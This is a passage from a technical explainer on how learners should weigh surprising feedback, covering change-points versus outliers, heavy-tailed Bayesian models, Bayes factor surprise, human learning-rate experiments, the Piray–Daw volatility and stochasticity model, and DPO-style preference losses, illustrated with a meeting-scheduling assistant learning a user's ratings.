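As shares of the total, these are 8% for an ordinary rating, 76% for a jump and 16% for an outlier. If the rating is ordinary, the best estimate is 4.5, halfway between 7 and 2. After a jump, the old ratings no longer help, so the best estimate is about 2. After an outlier, it stays at 7. The average of the three estimates, weighted by their shares, is 3.0, the same as a delta rule with a rate of 0.8 would give.

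If the assistant swaps the two probabilities, so that jumps have a 1% chance and outliers 5%, the shares become 8%, 15% and 77%. The estimate then moves only to 6.1, an effective learning rate of about 0.2. The table gives the results for four possible ratings.

| Rating received | Jumps likelier: effective rate | New estimate | Outliers likelier: effective rate | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
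| 6 | 0.51 | 6.5 | 0.49 | 6.5 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 5.3 | 0.44 | 5.7 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 4.3 | 0.32 | 5.7 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 3.0 | 0.19 | 6.1 |

A rating of 6 is ordinary, so it hardly matters which rare event is more common. As the rating becomes more surprising, one learning rate rises and the other falls. In the right-hand columns, a rating of 2 moves the estimate less than a 4 does. This is the severe kind of damping, in which a very unhappy user has less effect than a mildly disappointed one, and it is the correct response for this user.

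When a rating is too extreme for ordinary variation to plausibly explain, the learning rate approaches the share of the rare events that are changes of heart rather than mistakes, here 5/6 or 1/6. To decide whether the assistant should learn more or less from shocking feedback, a designer therefore needs to know whether changes of heart or mistakes cause more of the shocking ratings, not just how many surprises there are.

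### What the next rating adds

A learning rate of 0.2 for a very low rating may lead the assistant to ignore complaints, depending on what it does next.

For the user whose ratings are more likely to be outliers, the estimate is 6.1 after the first rating of 2, but the assistant has become much less certain. There is a 15% chance that the true opinion is now near 2, and the variance of the belief has risen from 1 to about 4.2. A second rating of 7 would return the estimate to just under 7, while another 2 would lower it to 2.5. A learner that applied a rate of 0.19 to each rating would still be at 5.3 after two ratings of 2.

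The second 2 has so much effect because jumps persist, unlike outliers. Two unrelated slips would require two rare events in a row, whereas a single jump would explain both ratings with one. With these numbers, a jump followed by an ordinary rating is about ten times as probable as two outliers in a row. An ideal learner can therefore discount a lone surprise heavily and still respond to a genuine correction as soon as the user repeats it.

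Nassar and colleagues' model of a task with oddballs includes a similar effect. If Ω is the probability that the latest outcome was an oddball, the learner's uncertainty rises by an amount proportional to Ω × (1 − Ω) × (prediction error)². The product Ω × (1 − Ω) is largest when Ω is one half and zero when the learner is sure whether the outcome was an oddball. As in the Pearce-Hall theory, a surprise can speed up later learning, but here only when the learner is unsure of the cause, so an obvious oddball does not change the next learning rate.

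This protection depends on outliers being unrelated to one another. A dishonest user can easily defeat it by giving the 2 twice. A missing feature can also defeat it. If the user objects only when a move embarrasses the junior colleague, the 2s will be scattered singly among 7s, and the assistant will discount each one as an isolated slip. Its arithmetic would be correct given its assumptions, but those assumptions don't allow for a concern that comes and goes for reasons the assistant cannot see.

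### Heavy tails

More generally, statisticians describe which of two conflicting sources of information should give way by comparing the tails of their distributions, meaning how fast the probability falls for values far from the centre.

The tails of a bell curve fall extremely fast. Five units from the centre, a bell curve with variance 1 has about 4 millionths of its peak height. The Cauchy distribution has a similar hump in the middle but much heavier tails. Five units from the centre, a standard Cauchy curve still has 1/26, or about 4%, of its peak height.

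To combine a belief with a rating, Bayes' rule takes each candidate opinion and multiplies the height of the belief at that candidate by the height of the error distribution at the gap between the candidate and the rating. The table shows this calculation for three candidates when the belief centres on 7 and the rating is 2, with each curve's peak set to 1.

| Shape of belief | Shape of rating errors | Support for 7 | Support for 4.5 | Support for 2 |
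|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | Bell curve | 0.000004 | 0.002 | 0.000004 |
| Bell curve | Cauchy | 0.04 | 0.006 | 0.000004 |
| Cauchy | Bell curve | 0.000004 | 0.006 | 0.04 |
| Cauchy | Cauchy | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

If the belief and the errors both follow bell curves, the assistant compromises at 4.5, as a Kalman filter would. If only the errors have heavy tails, a very inaccurate rating is much more plausible than a large change of opinion, so the assistant stays near 7. If only the belief has heavy tails, it moves to 2. If both have heavy tails, the assistant has two plausible answers, one near 7 and one at 2, and their average would describe neither.

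Philip Dawid in 1973 and Anthony O'Hagan in 1979 worked out conditions under which conflicts resolve in this way. O'Hagan and Pericchi (2012) review fifty years of research on the idea in *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution*. They object to the bell-curve compromise because it can contradict both sources. An estimate of 4.5 is equally hard to reconcile with a long run of 7s and with a 2. With heavy tails, the learner usually favours one source and rejects the other wholly or partly as the conflict grows.

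In the second row of the table, a rating 5 points from the estimate moves it by a little over 0.4 points. On a scale with no upper or lower limit, a rating 50 points away would move it by only about 0.04. Statisticians call such a learning rule redescending, because a data point's influence first rises and then falls back toward zero as the point becomes more surprising. Some of the losses developers use in preference training have the same property. In the third row, by contrast, an extreme rating almost completely determines the new estimate.

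The worked example with jumps and outliers follows the same principle. The chance of a jump gives the assistant's belief about today's opinion a heavy tail, and the chance of an outlier gives the rating errors one too. In that example the assistant still gives some weight to both its belief and the new rating, because it allows for both events and a ten-point scale leaves little room for extremes.

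An assistant can hold a heavy-tailed belief because it suspects that the rater's preferences have changed, or that its old estimate was never right, perhaps because it misread the earlier feedback. Both suspicions have the same effect on the estimate after one surprising rating. If the preferences changed, the old ratings are still correct for their time, but if the assistant misread them, it should go back and reinterpret them.

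O'Hagan and Pericchi note that the proofs cover fairly simple models, from a single observation of one quantity up to models with many such quantities, but not the more complex Bayesian models that practitioners routinely use. Nobody can use the theorems to predict how a large network would resolve a conflict between its training and new feedback. But the theorems do show that, for a simple learner, the choice of tails determines whether it learns more or less from extreme surprises, even if the designer didn't consider this.

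### Bayes factor surprise

*Learning in Volatile Environments with the Bayes Factor Surprise* (Liakoni, Modirshanechi and colleagues, 2019) studies a world that has jumps but no outliers. In its example, a friend walks from her office to meet you at a coffee shop every day, crossing a river on the way. Her arrival time varies around a stable average, depending on traffic and her workload. One day a new bridge opens, and from then on she arrives earlier. You can notice the change and adjust your schedule without discussing it with her.

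They define a measure of surprise that suits this situation:

Bayes factor surprise = P(feedback under the starting belief) / P(feedback under the current belief)

The starting belief is what the learner thought before it had any data, and what it would go back to after a jump. Bayes factor surprise measures how much better the learner would have predicted the feedback from its starting belief than from its current one. If the meeting assistant's starting belief is spread evenly from 0 to 10, a rating of 6 has a surprise of 0.46, which means the current belief predicted it better. A rating of 2 has a surprise of about 180.

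Liakoni and colleagues then prove that exact Bayesian learning in such a world amounts to mixing two responses. One is to integrate the feedback into the old belief as if nothing had changed. The other is to reset, forgetting the past and learning from the new feedback alone. The weight on resetting is what they call the adaptation rate:

adaptation rate = *mS* / (1 + *mS*)

Here *S* is the Bayes factor surprise, and *m* (no longer the estimate) is the probability of a jump divided by the probability of no jump. With a 5% chance of a jump, *m* is 0.053, and the adaptation rate is 0.02 for the rating of 6 and 0.90 for the rating of 2. For the rating of 2, the new estimate is 0.10 × 4.5 + 0.90 × 2.05, or about 2.3. The reset estimate, 2.05, is slightly above 2 because the opinion cannot lie below 0. If jumps happened only once in a thousand ratings, the adaptation rate for the rating of 2 would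 be 0.15.

The adaptation rate in the formula equals the probability that a jump has just occurred, given the new feedback. A learner that follows the formula therefore estimates how likely it is that the past has become irrelevant and forgets the past to that degree, rather than reacting to surprise itself.

The ratio also deals with the objection that Faraji and colleagues raised against measuring surprise by probability alone. The green BMW in their example is about as improbable for a learner with no history as it is under your current beliefs, so the ratio is close to 1. For a typed correction, the ratio is large only if a learner with no history would have found the sentence much easier to predict than the system did.

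Exact learning by this method needs more memory with every piece of feedback, because the learner has to keep a separate belief for every possible time of the last jump. Liakoni and colleagues derive three approximations that need only a fixed amount of memory and keep the same adaptation rate. In their simulations, these estimated the hidden values better than other approximate methods, and about as well as some that need more computing resources.

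The formula always makes a learner forget more after a larger Bayes factor surprise. This is right when only a jump could explain the surprise. But your friend will also arrive early if she gets a lift one afternoon, and a learner using the formula would take this as evidence for a new bridge. An earlier rule from Faraji and colleagues has a similar bias, because it speeds up learning whenever feedback clashes with a firm belief. They present it as an advantage that the learner doesn't need to know how its surroundings change over time. But the examples above differ in how the surroundings change, and a learner that doesn't know this has no grounds for treating a shocking rating as news rather than a mistake.

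For a world with outliers and no jumps, Nassar and colleagues give the counterpart:

learning rate = *τ* × (1 − Ω)

where *τ* is the ordinary rate from the Kalman filter and Ω is again the probability of an oddball. Suppose the assistant's user never has a sudden change of heart but 5% of ratings are outliers. After a 2, Ω is 0.91, so the rate is 0.5 × 0.09, or about 0.05, and the estimate moves only to 6.8. With a 5% chance of jumps and no outliers, the same rating took the estimate to 2.3.

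### How people respond to jumps and outliers

The theory's prediction about people is easy to test. If people consider what caused a surprise, the same surprise should make them learn more in one setting and less in another, whereas the setting should not matter if surprise itself drives learning.

Nassar and colleagues asked 39 adults to block cannonballs fired by a hidden cannon at the centre of a circle. On each trial, participants placed a shield on the circle to block the next ball. In the change-point condition, the cannon usually kept its aim, but on each trial it had a 0.14 probability of turning to a random new direction and staying there. In the oddball condition, the aim drifted slightly from trial to trial, and each ball had a 0.14 probability of landing at a random point on the circle, regardless of the aim. Participants completed 240 trials in each condition, after the experimenters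 had explained how both conditions worked and let them practise with the cannon visible.

The experimenters measured how far people moved the shield for a given prediction error. Participants learned more from surprising shots when the cannon could change its aim, and less when stray balls could appear. The difference between the conditions was very large compared with its statistical error. These two strong effects cancelled out, so surprise had no reliable effect on learning when the data from both conditions were averaged.

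Nassar and colleagues also recorded participants' brain activity through electrodes on the scalp. A surprising shot in either condition produced a larger P300, a positive voltage that begins about 300 milliseconds after an event. When the cannon could change its aim, people with a larger P300 on a given trial then moved the shield further for the same error. When stray balls could appear, a larger P300 went with a smaller movement. No brain signal tracked learning in the same way in both conditions. The researchers suggest that the brain first registers the surprise, then interprets it according to the setting. One mechanism they propose is that a surprise prompts people to assign the event to a different cause. After a change of aim, people would start afresh with the new cause, and after a stray ball they would treat the event as separate and return to the old cause. The correlations fit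 this account, but they do not show that the P300 itself changes what people learn.

These participants knew which kind of surprise to expect, but an assistant with a new user usually would not. The 31 people in a 2016 experiment at the California Institute of Technology didn't know either. In *Neural Mechanisms Behind Identification of Leptokurtic Noise and Adaptive Behavioral Response*, d'Acremont and Bossaerts had them steer a robot after a target that moved around a circle. After every move, participants set a slider between 0 (leave the robot where it is) and 1 (move it all the way to the target), so the slider's position directly showed their learning rate on each trial.

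The target's position was the sum of a true position, which changed on every trial, and an error. In one condition, the changes in true position were small and the errors had heavy tails. Most errors were small, but 15% came from a distribution eight times as wide, so the target sometimes jumped away and came back on the next trial. In the other condition, the changes in true position had heavy tails and the errors were small, so when the target jumped, it stayed in its new place. Unexpected jumps were equally frequent and equally large in both conditions.

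The best strategy in the first condition seems odd, because the robot should follow small movements of the target closely, since they are likely to be real, but barely move after large ones. Participants correctly lowered their learning rates after leaps that would reverse and raised them after leaps that would last. In both conditions they adjusted less than an ideal learner would have, so they followed the temporary leaps too far and the lasting ones not far enough.

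Learning to discount a surprise took much longer than learning to follow one. People's responses settled after about 80 trials when leaps were permanent, but their learning rates were still approaching the ideal after several hundred when leaps were temporary. Their prediction errors, relative to the ideal learner's, were also 67% larger in the temporary condition than in the permanent one. With practice they decided more quickly about permanent leaps but not about temporary ones, which suggests that discounting a leap still took effort. The ideal learner is a demanding standard, though, because it started with the exact probabilities, which participants had to discover.

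Under the Kalman filter, the learning rate should not depend on surprise when the truth only drifts. Foucault, Weber and Hunt (2025) tested this separately in *Environmental dynamics shape human learning*, in two experiments with 30 people each. Participants tried to catch beams from a star, and the beams' average direction either jumped occasionally or drifted slightly on every trial. Learning rates rose steeply with the size of the error in the jumping condition, but stayed much more level in the drifting condition once errors exceeded about 10 degrees. A model built for jumps fit every participant in the jumping condition better than a model built for drift, while the drift model fit better for 90% of participants in the drifting condition. For errors of the same size, participants in both conditions also used lower rates when the beams were more scattered, as the *s* in the filter requires.

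People's learning rates were low for very small errors in both conditions, which the filter does not predict. The researchers' models reproduced this only because they included a reluctance to move the paddle for tiny gains. A reviewer of *Environmental dynamics shape human learning* observed that without this reluctance, the drift model's rate is almost constant, at slightly more than 0.5. The reviewer also questioned whether a model that includes it still counts as purely ideal. The reluctance matters little for large surprises, where the two conditions differ most.

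Some researchers prefer to write the learning rate directly as a function of the error and leave the cause out. Ikwunne, Parham and Pulcu (2025), in *A nonlinear relationship between prediction errors and learning rates in human reinforcement-learning*, fitted such functions to existing data sets and to a new experiment. Their preferred one is

learning rate = exp(−*δ* × (−log |prediction error|)^*λ*)

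for errors between −1 and 1, where *δ* and *λ* are positive numbers that differ from person to person. It can bend in many ways, and they found that it described people's choices well. But for any values of *δ* and *λ* the rate goes up as the error grows, or at most stays level. The function cannot describe the participants who ignored stray cannonballs. Ikwunne and colleagues themselves say that tying the rate to the error is a poor way to learn when surroundings are stable but noisy, and they suggest making a simpler version of their function flatter as the noise increases. Even then the rate would never fall as the surprise grew.

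d'Acremont and Bossaerts had more success with a rule that takes its cue from what follows a surprise. After a leap, it raises the learning rate if successive errors have tended to point the same way, which suggests that the learner is lagging behind a real change. It lowers the rate if they have tended to reverse. The rule needs no advance knowledge of which condition it is in, and it matched participants' slider settings more closely than the ideal Bayesian learner did.

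## Learning how noisy and how changeable the feedback is

The Kalman filter needs values for the volatility, *v*, and the stochasticity, *s*, to set a learning rate. Nobody knows either number for a new user, so the assistant has to estimate both from the same ratings it uses to estimate the user's opinion.

Researchers first built learners that estimate volatility but treat stochasticity as known. These learners make predictable errors when stochasticity changes.

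### Estimating volatility alone

Behrens, Woolrich and colleagues (2007), in *Learning the value of information in an uncertain world*, had people choose repeatedly between two options, one of which was more likely to be rewarded. In one stretch of the task the better option stayed the same, and in another it switched every 30 or 40 choices. A Bayesian learner that estimates volatility as it goes should learn faster in the second stretch, and people did. The review *Understanding learning through uncertainty and bias* credits the study with the first evidence that people raise their learning rates when the odds change often.

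People can also keep two learning rates at once. In *Learning environment-specific learning rates*, participants played slot machines in a stable casino and a volatile one, switching between them at random from trial to trial. They used higher rates in the volatile casino, as did the 51 people in a second experiment. An assistant could likewise use a higher rate for a user's changeable taste in lunch than for their settled views about meetings.

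Christoph Mathys and colleagues turned the idea into a general tool in 2011, the hierarchical Gaussian filter. Katthagen, Fromm and colleagues (2022), in *Models of Dynamic Belief Updating in Psychosis*, describe its three levels, which would work as follows for the meeting assistant:

- The first level is the feedback itself, such as a rating of 2.
- The second level is the user's opinion of having meetings moved. As in the Kalman filter, the assistant holds an estimate *m* with uncertainty *w*.
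- The third level is a belief about how changeable that opinion is. Call it *z*.

The third level controls how fast the second one learns:

learning rate = *p* / (1 / (*w* + exp(*κz* + *ω*)) + *p*)

Here *p* is the precision of the feedback, which is one divided by its variance. The number *ω* sets a baseline for how far opinions drift, and *κ* sets how strongly the belief about changeability affects the learning rate. If *κ* is zero, the third level has no effect.

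Since *p* is 1/*s*, writing *v* for exp(*κz* + *ω*) turns the formula into (*w* + *v*) / (*w* + *v* + *s*), which is the Kalman filter's learning rate. Unlike in the Kalman filter, *v* changes with experience. After each rating, *z* rises if the squared prediction error was larger than *w* + *v* + *s*, the average squared error that the filter's current settings imply, and falls if it was smaller. Another parameter, *ϑ*, sets how quickly *z* can change.

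Katthagen and colleagues note that researchers often cannot recover the filter's *ϑ* reliably, even from simulated data where they know its true value. The filter also assumes that opinions drift gradually, and in simulations with abrupt reversals it did worse than models built for sudden changes.

### Reading noise as change

A more basic problem is that *s* stays fixed. Suppose the assistant's filter has *s* set to 1 and *w* + *v* equal to 1, so its learning rate is 0.5 and its predicted average squared error is 2. An erratic user's opinion stays at 7, but their ratings have a variance of 9. The squared errors are far above 2, so *z* rises, and *v* rises with it. Because *s* is fixed at 1, the filter can account for such large errors only by raising *v*, which moves its learning rate towards 0.9 or beyond.

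The right learning rate for this user is 0.1 or lower. As with the hybrid rule, the faster learning also increases the errors that caused it. This user's squared errors would average 9.5 at a learning rate of 0.1 and 16.4 at 0.9, because at the higher rate the estimate moves most of the way to every stray rating.

A model that estimates only volatility raises its learning rate when outcomes become noisier. Experiments like the one by Behrens and colleagues could not reveal this fault. Piray and Daw point out that each outcome in such tasks is either rewarded or not, so its variance depends only on the probability of reward, and the experimenter cannot change the noise separately. Other experiments asked people to predict numbers and varied the noise from block to block. People lowered their learning rates in the noisier blocks, contrary to what the model predicts.

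### Telling the two apart

A change of opinion carries over into later ratings and a careless tap does not, so although both make ratings more variable, they leave different patterns over time. Piray and Daw measure the pattern by the correlation between each outcome and the next:

autocorrelation = covariance of successive outcomes / variance of outcomes

Volatility increases the covariance between neighbouring outcomes, because they share most of the same drift. It also increases the variance, but the net effect is a higher autocorrelation. Stochasticity increases only the variance, so it lowers the autocorrelation.

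Their 2021 model uses this difference to estimate *v* and *s* together. It does so with a particle filter, which tries out many guesses in parallel. Each guess, or particle, consists of a value for *v*, a value for *s*, and a Kalman filter that runs on those values. The model takes three steps for each new outcome:

1. It changes every particle's *v* and *s* slightly at random, since the true values may be changing too.
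2. It weights each particle by the probability that the particle gave to the outcome. That probability comes from a bell curve centred on the particle's estimate, with a variance of *w* + *v* + *s*. If a few particles come to hold most of the weight, the model copies them and drops the rest.
3. Each particle updates its own estimate at its own learning rate.

The model's overall estimate and learning rate are weighted averages across the particles. Piray and Daw found that 100 particles were enough for a good approximation.

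A small version with two particles, whose settings stay fixed, shows how the weights work. One particle has the settings of the erratic user from the Kalman filter example (*v* = 0, *s* = 9), and the other has the settings of the user who often changes their mind (*v* = 8, *s* = 1). Both start with an estimate of 7 and a *w* of 1, and the assistant at first treats them as equally likely. The table covers two people who each give a first rating of 2. One keeps giving 2s, while the other's ratings scatter.

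| Rating number | Run of 2s: rating | Chance user is changeable | Overall estimate | Scatter: rating | Chance user is changeable | Overall estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 4.5 | 2 | 50% | 4.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 73% | 3.1 | 9 | 14% | 7.0 |
| 3 | 2 | 87% | 2.5 | 4 | 8% | 6.3 |
| 4 | 2 | 93% | 2.2 | 10 | 3% | 6.9 |
| 5 | 2 | 96% | 2.1 | 5 | 2% | 6.6 |

The first rating of 2 leaves the odds at 50%, because both particles gave it the same probability. The erratic particle then predicts that the next rating will be about 6.5, and the changeable one predicts about 2.5, so the second rating is the first that can shift the odds.

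The learning rate changes along with the odds. For the first rating it is 0.5, halfway between the two particles' rates. By the sixth it is 0.87 for the person with the run of 2s and 0.08 for the person whose ratings scatter. (The full model could also discover a third kind of user. If the 2s went on for long enough, it would conclude that this person neither drifts much nor rates carelessly.)

### Removing half of the model

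Piray and Daw tested the full model on simulated data in a 2×2 design, with volatility at 0.5 or 1.5 and stochasticity at 1 or 3. The model had to estimate both from the data. The table shows the learning rates that a Kalman filter would converge to if it were given the true values.

| | Stochasticity 1 | Stochasticity 3 |
|---|---|---|
| **Volatility 0.5** | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| **Volatility 1.5** | 0.69 | 0.50 |

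The right learning rate is 0.50 in two opposite corners of the table, although outcomes vary far more in one than in the other. In the long run, the right rate depends on the ratio of volatility to stochasticity. Across 10,000 simulations, the model estimated both quantities well enough that its learning rate was higher under high volatility and lower under high stochasticity.

They then froze the model's estimate of either *v* or *s*, and called the resulting models "lesioned", after the term for damage to part of the brain. With stochasticity frozen, the model learned faster as the noise increased, so the effect of noise reversed rather than disappeared. With volatility frozen, the model learned more slowly as the true value changed faster.

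This happens because evidence for one explanation weakens the case for the other, which statisticians call explaining away. A learner with good evidence that ratings are noisy has less reason to think that the user's opinion has changed. If the learner cannot consider one of the explanations, it attributes all the unexplained surprise to the other, which moves its learning rate in the wrong direction. The hierarchical Gaussian filter with a fixed *s* behaves like the model that cannot estimate stochasticity.

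So a designer who gives an assistant a good estimate of volatility but only a guess at stochasticity may do worse than one who uses a fixed learning rate. With a fixed rate, the assistant would still respond too strongly to a noisy user, but its response would not grow as the user became noisier.

### Both animal theories from one model

The joint model offers a new interpretation of two experiments that seemed to support opposite theories. Hall and Pearce's rats learned faster about a stronger shock after an omitted shock had surprised them. In the partial reinforcement experiments, animals that had received rewards only some of the time took longer to stop responding when the rewards ended.

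Piray and Daw simulated the first experiment with 100 trials of a steady weak shock, followed by five omissions (Hall and Pearce had used two). After so many regular trials, several errors in the same direction suggest that the world has changed. The model's estimate of volatility rose, while its estimate of stochasticity stayed about the same as in the control group. It then learned faster when the strong shock arrived, which is the Pearce-Hall effect.

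In the second simulation, the reward came at random on half the trials. The errors were large but went in both directions from the start, with no shift from one level to another. The model attributed most of the error to stochasticity, so it learned slowly when the rewards stopped, as Mackintosh's theory would suggest. A model that estimates only volatility predicts fast learning instead, because it treats the irregular rewards as evidence of change.

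The reconciliation covers only part of the dispute. Piray and Daw limit it to how fast animals learn about a single cue, whereas Mackintosh's rule was mainly about which of several cues gets the animal's attention. They acknowledge that others had already explained partial reinforcement statistically. Their contribution was to produce both effects in one learner with the same settings.

For the meeting assistant, the history before a surprise therefore matters as much as the surprise itself. If a user has given 7s for months and then gives several 2s, the assistant is in a similar position to the rats with the omitted shocks and should learn faster. It can learn little from the same 2s if the ratings have always jumped between 2 and 10.

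### Amygdala damage and anxiety

If the brain estimates noise and changeability separately, damage to one estimate should reverse the effect on learning, as it does in the lesioned models. Piray and Daw find this pattern in studies of the amygdala, a region deep in the brain important for learning about rewards and threats. Peter Holland and Michela Gallagher trained rats on a sequence of a light and a tone that led to food half the time, then changed the sequence for some of them. Healthy rats learned faster after the change, but rats with damage to part of the amygdala learned more slowly than similarly damaged rats that had seen no change.

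The model reproduces this if the damage fixes volatility at a low value, so that the rats mistake the change for noise. It also accounts for the finding that amygdala damage in monkeys did more harm when a perfectly reliable rule reversed than when an unreliable one did, although the reliable rule is much easier to learn. A reversal is more surprising after perfect regularity, so a learner that mistakes surprise for noise learns more slowly from it.

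Piray and Daw propose the opposite fault for anxiety. Anxious people may underestimate stochasticity, and so take bad luck as a sign that something has changed. In a study of 122 people, those with anxiety were more likely than others to switch options after a loss, as the model predicts. But the model also predicts higher learning rates in anxious people generally, and Piray and Daw concede that an earlier experiment by Browning and colleagues found no significant overall effect. They argue that the experiment may have been too small to detect one.

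Larger and more direct tests have given the proposal partial support. *Dissociating volatility and stochasticity reveals transdiagnostic computational signatures of psychopathology* (Fang and Piray, 2026) measured learning and psychiatric symptoms in 2,532 people. Those with more symptoms of anxiety and depression had higher learning rates overall. But across the whole sample, symptoms did not predict how people responded to noise, which is where the fault lies according to the proposal. The link appeared only when the researchers compared people who learned faster under noise with people who learned more slowly under volatility. *The relationship between anxious traits and learning about changes in stochasticity* also reports mixed results, with more anxious people reacting more to losses under high noise, but only when volatility was low.

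### Tests that vary both

Piray and Daw (2024), in *Computational processes of simultaneous learning of stochasticity and volatility in humans*, tested whether people can distinguish noise from change using outcomes alone. Participants moved a bucket to catch bags of coins from an invisible bird. The bird drifted from trial torial (volatility), and the wind blew each bag off course (stochasticity). Participants saw four birds, each in different weather, for 50 trials each, covering every combination of high and low volatility and stochasticity. The instructions explained that the bird and the wind were separate influences, but not how strong either was.

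In two experiments, the first with 223 people and the second with 420, participants on average learned faster when the bird moved more and learned more slowly when the wind was stronger. Fang and Piray found the same in their larger sample. They also found it in two tasks with all-or-nothing outcomes. In these tasks, an animal could switch sides of a beach, and waves could separately move what it had left there.

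The 2024 experiments also suggest that people respond to whether successive errors point the same way, as in the rule that d'Acremont and Bossaerts tested. Participants' learning rates rose by about 0.03 on average after two errors with the same sign, and fell by about 0.03 after two with opposite signs. People also took longer to respond when the product of the last two errors was close to zero and so gave little evidence either way. The joint model reproduced the changes in learning rate. Several older models, including the hierarchical Gaussian filter, did not, and none of them fitted people's choices as well as the joint model did.

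The averages hide large differences between people. In the first experiment, almost 30% of participants learned faster when the wind was stronger, and 35% learned more slowly when the bird moved more. Some of these reversals may be measurement error, since each block had only 50 trials, but in the second experiment people who made either reversal performed worse than those who adjusted in the right direction. Few people made both mistakes, which is much as we would expect if they had trouble estimating one quantity and attributed the surprise to the other.

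Another experiment found that people lacked this skill with noise. In *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty*, Pulcu and Browning (2025) had 70 people choose between shapes that brought wins and losses of varying size. High noise and high volatility produced a similar range of outcomes, so participants could tell them apart only by the order of the outcomes. Participants learned faster when volatility was high, but more noise did not slow them down. When volatility was low, more noise made them learn faster.

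To find out why, Pulcu and Browning took a Bayesian learner that estimates both noise and volatility, and blurred its estimates until its choices resembled each participant's. The best match required blurring the noise estimates more than the volatility estimates, and the blurred learner often mistook noisy periods for volatile ones. They had fitted the blurring to the same choices it was meant to explain, so they looked for separate evidence in participants' pupils, which tend to widen when people revise their beliefs. Pupil size followed the blurred learner's estimates of noise better than it followed the actual noise level in each block.

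Foucault and colleagues suggest a different reason for the conflict. Pulcu and Browning did not tell participants how outcomes changed, whereas the instructions in the bird task described steady drift. People without such instructions may assume that sudden jumps are possible. Noise produces more large errors, and a learner who expects jumps will mistake some of those errors for jumps and learn faster. On this account, people respond sensibly given what they assume about how outcomes change, but the assumption is wrong. Both explanations could be true, and neither experiment can tell them apart.

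The disagreement matters for a value learner because its designer can choose which assumptions it starts with. If an assistant starts with the right account of how opinions and ratings vary, it only has to estimate how much they vary, which is easier than what Pulcu and Browning's participants had to do.

### How many ratings it takes

An assistant can use the order of its surprises without running a full particle filter. Suppose it applies a delta rule with a fixed rate of 0.2. If the user's opinion stays fixed and the ratings vary only because of noise, the correlation between successive prediction errors will be −0.1. If the opinion drifts and the user rates exactly, it will be 0.8. (For a learning rate *k*, the two values are −*k*/2 and 1 − *k*.) A long run of errors in one direction therefore suggests that the assistant's estimate is wrong or out of date. Noise shows up mostly as a lack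 of such runs, because at a low learning rate the errors change sign only slightly more often than coin flips would.

The pattern becomes clear sooner when the possible users differ more. In the two-particle example, which compared extreme users, three 2s in a row were enough for odds of more than 6 to 1, and five for odds of 24 to 1. Suppose instead that one possible user calls for a long-run learning rate of 0.3 and the other for 0.6, and that both produce equally large surprises. The assistant would then need roughly 35 to 55 ratings on average to reach odds of 20 to 1, and few people will rate the same kind of action that often.

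People can quickly learn how noisy feedback is when they know what to look for. Foucault and colleagues also had participants choose a narrow or a wide paddle, depending on how scattered they thought the beams were. Participants knew in advance that the beams had just two levels of scatter. After the scatter increased, they took about three beams to switch to the wide paddle for good. After a jump in the beams' direction, they used the wide paddle for only about two beams before going back to the narrow one. The people who followed d'Acremont and Bossaerts's moving target had no such advance knowledge, and needed 80 trials or more.

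An assistant cannot learn how noisy or changeable feedback is from a single correction. From one surprising rating, it can infer that *w* + *v* + *s* is probably larger than it thought, but not which of the three is responsible. If it treats the rating as a change in the user's preferences or as a mistake, it is relying on what it believed beforehand. Those beliefs can still be good. An assistant with many users could start with the volatility and stochasticity typical of earlier users and adjust them for each new person.

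The assistant can also go wrong by stopping moving meetings after the first rating of 2, because without a second rating it will never learn whether the first was a slip. It could ask the user to rate the same action again a few minutes later. The user's opinion is unlikely to change much in that time, so any difference between the two ratings is mostly noise. The second rating would be less useful if the user remembered the first and repeated it.

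The assistant will mistake scattered surprises for noise if they come from a concern it doesn't represent, such as the junior colleague's embarrassment. It will raise its estimate of stochasticity and so learn less from everything this user says about moved meetings.

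## Surprising comparisons in preference training

Language models learn much of what people want before any individual user gives them feedback. An annotator reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one, and developers train the model on thousands of these choices. Many data sets have only one choice per pair, so developers cannot wait to see whether the annotator repeats a surprising choice, as the meeting assistant could with ratings. How much the choice counts depends on the loss function, the formula whose value developers try to minimise during training.

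### The Bradley-Terry model and DPO

The usual model of these choices comes from a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. It gives each response a reward and predicts

P(annotator prefers A to B) = σ(reward of A − reward of B)

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). This is the formula from *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* with two options and *β* set to 1. Suppose a model gives a reward of 3 to a reply that moves the meeting straight away, and 1 to a reply that asks first. It then predicts that the annotator will prefer the first reply with probability σ(2), or 0.88.

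Developers originally trained a separate reward model on the comparisons, then used reinforcement learning to make the language model produce responses with high rewards. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, removed the separate model. In their method, known as DPO, the reward comes from the language model's own probabilities:

reward of a response = *β* × log(its probability under the model in training / its probability under the starting model)

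Here *β* sets how strongly training holds the model near its starting point. The reward margin of a label is the reward of the response the annotator chose minus the reward of the one they rejected. It is positive when the model agrees with the annotator. The loss for each label is

loss = −log σ(reward margin)

Since σ(reward margin) is the probability *p* that the model gave to the annotator's choice, the loss is the logarithmic surprise of the label. To reduce it, training makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely. The strength of this push depends on a weight:

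DPO weight = 1 − *p*

The weight is the probability the model gave to the opposite label. If the annotator prefers the reply that asks first, *p* is 0.12 and the weight is 0.88. If the annotator prefers the reply that moves the meeting, the weight is 0.12, so the unexpected label counts about seven times as much. The weighting seems to matter in practice, because Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without it could make the language model degenerate.

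DPO learns most from the most surprising labels, but it does not use a higher learning rate for them. The weight it gives each label is the prediction error of the delta rule, with the annotator's choice counted as 1. This weight cannot exceed 1, so labels with margins of −6 and −12 get almost the same weight.

### Allowing for a known share of errors

The ceiling limits the influence of any single wrong label. But a wrong label that contradicts the model's confident prediction still gets nearly the full weight, and the model will learn from it.

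Two early remedies assume that the developer knows the share of labels, *ε*, that are wrong. Conservative DPO, which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, treats each of the annotator's choices as correct with probability 1 − *ε*. The weight becomes 1 − *p* − *ε*, which turns negative once *p* exceeds 1 − *ε*. This keeps the model from becoming more certain than the labels justify.

Robust DPO, which Chowdhury and colleagues published in 2024, subtracts the expected effect of the wrong labels:

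loss = [(1 − *ε*) × loss for the label − *ε* × loss for the opposite label] / (1 − 2*ε*)

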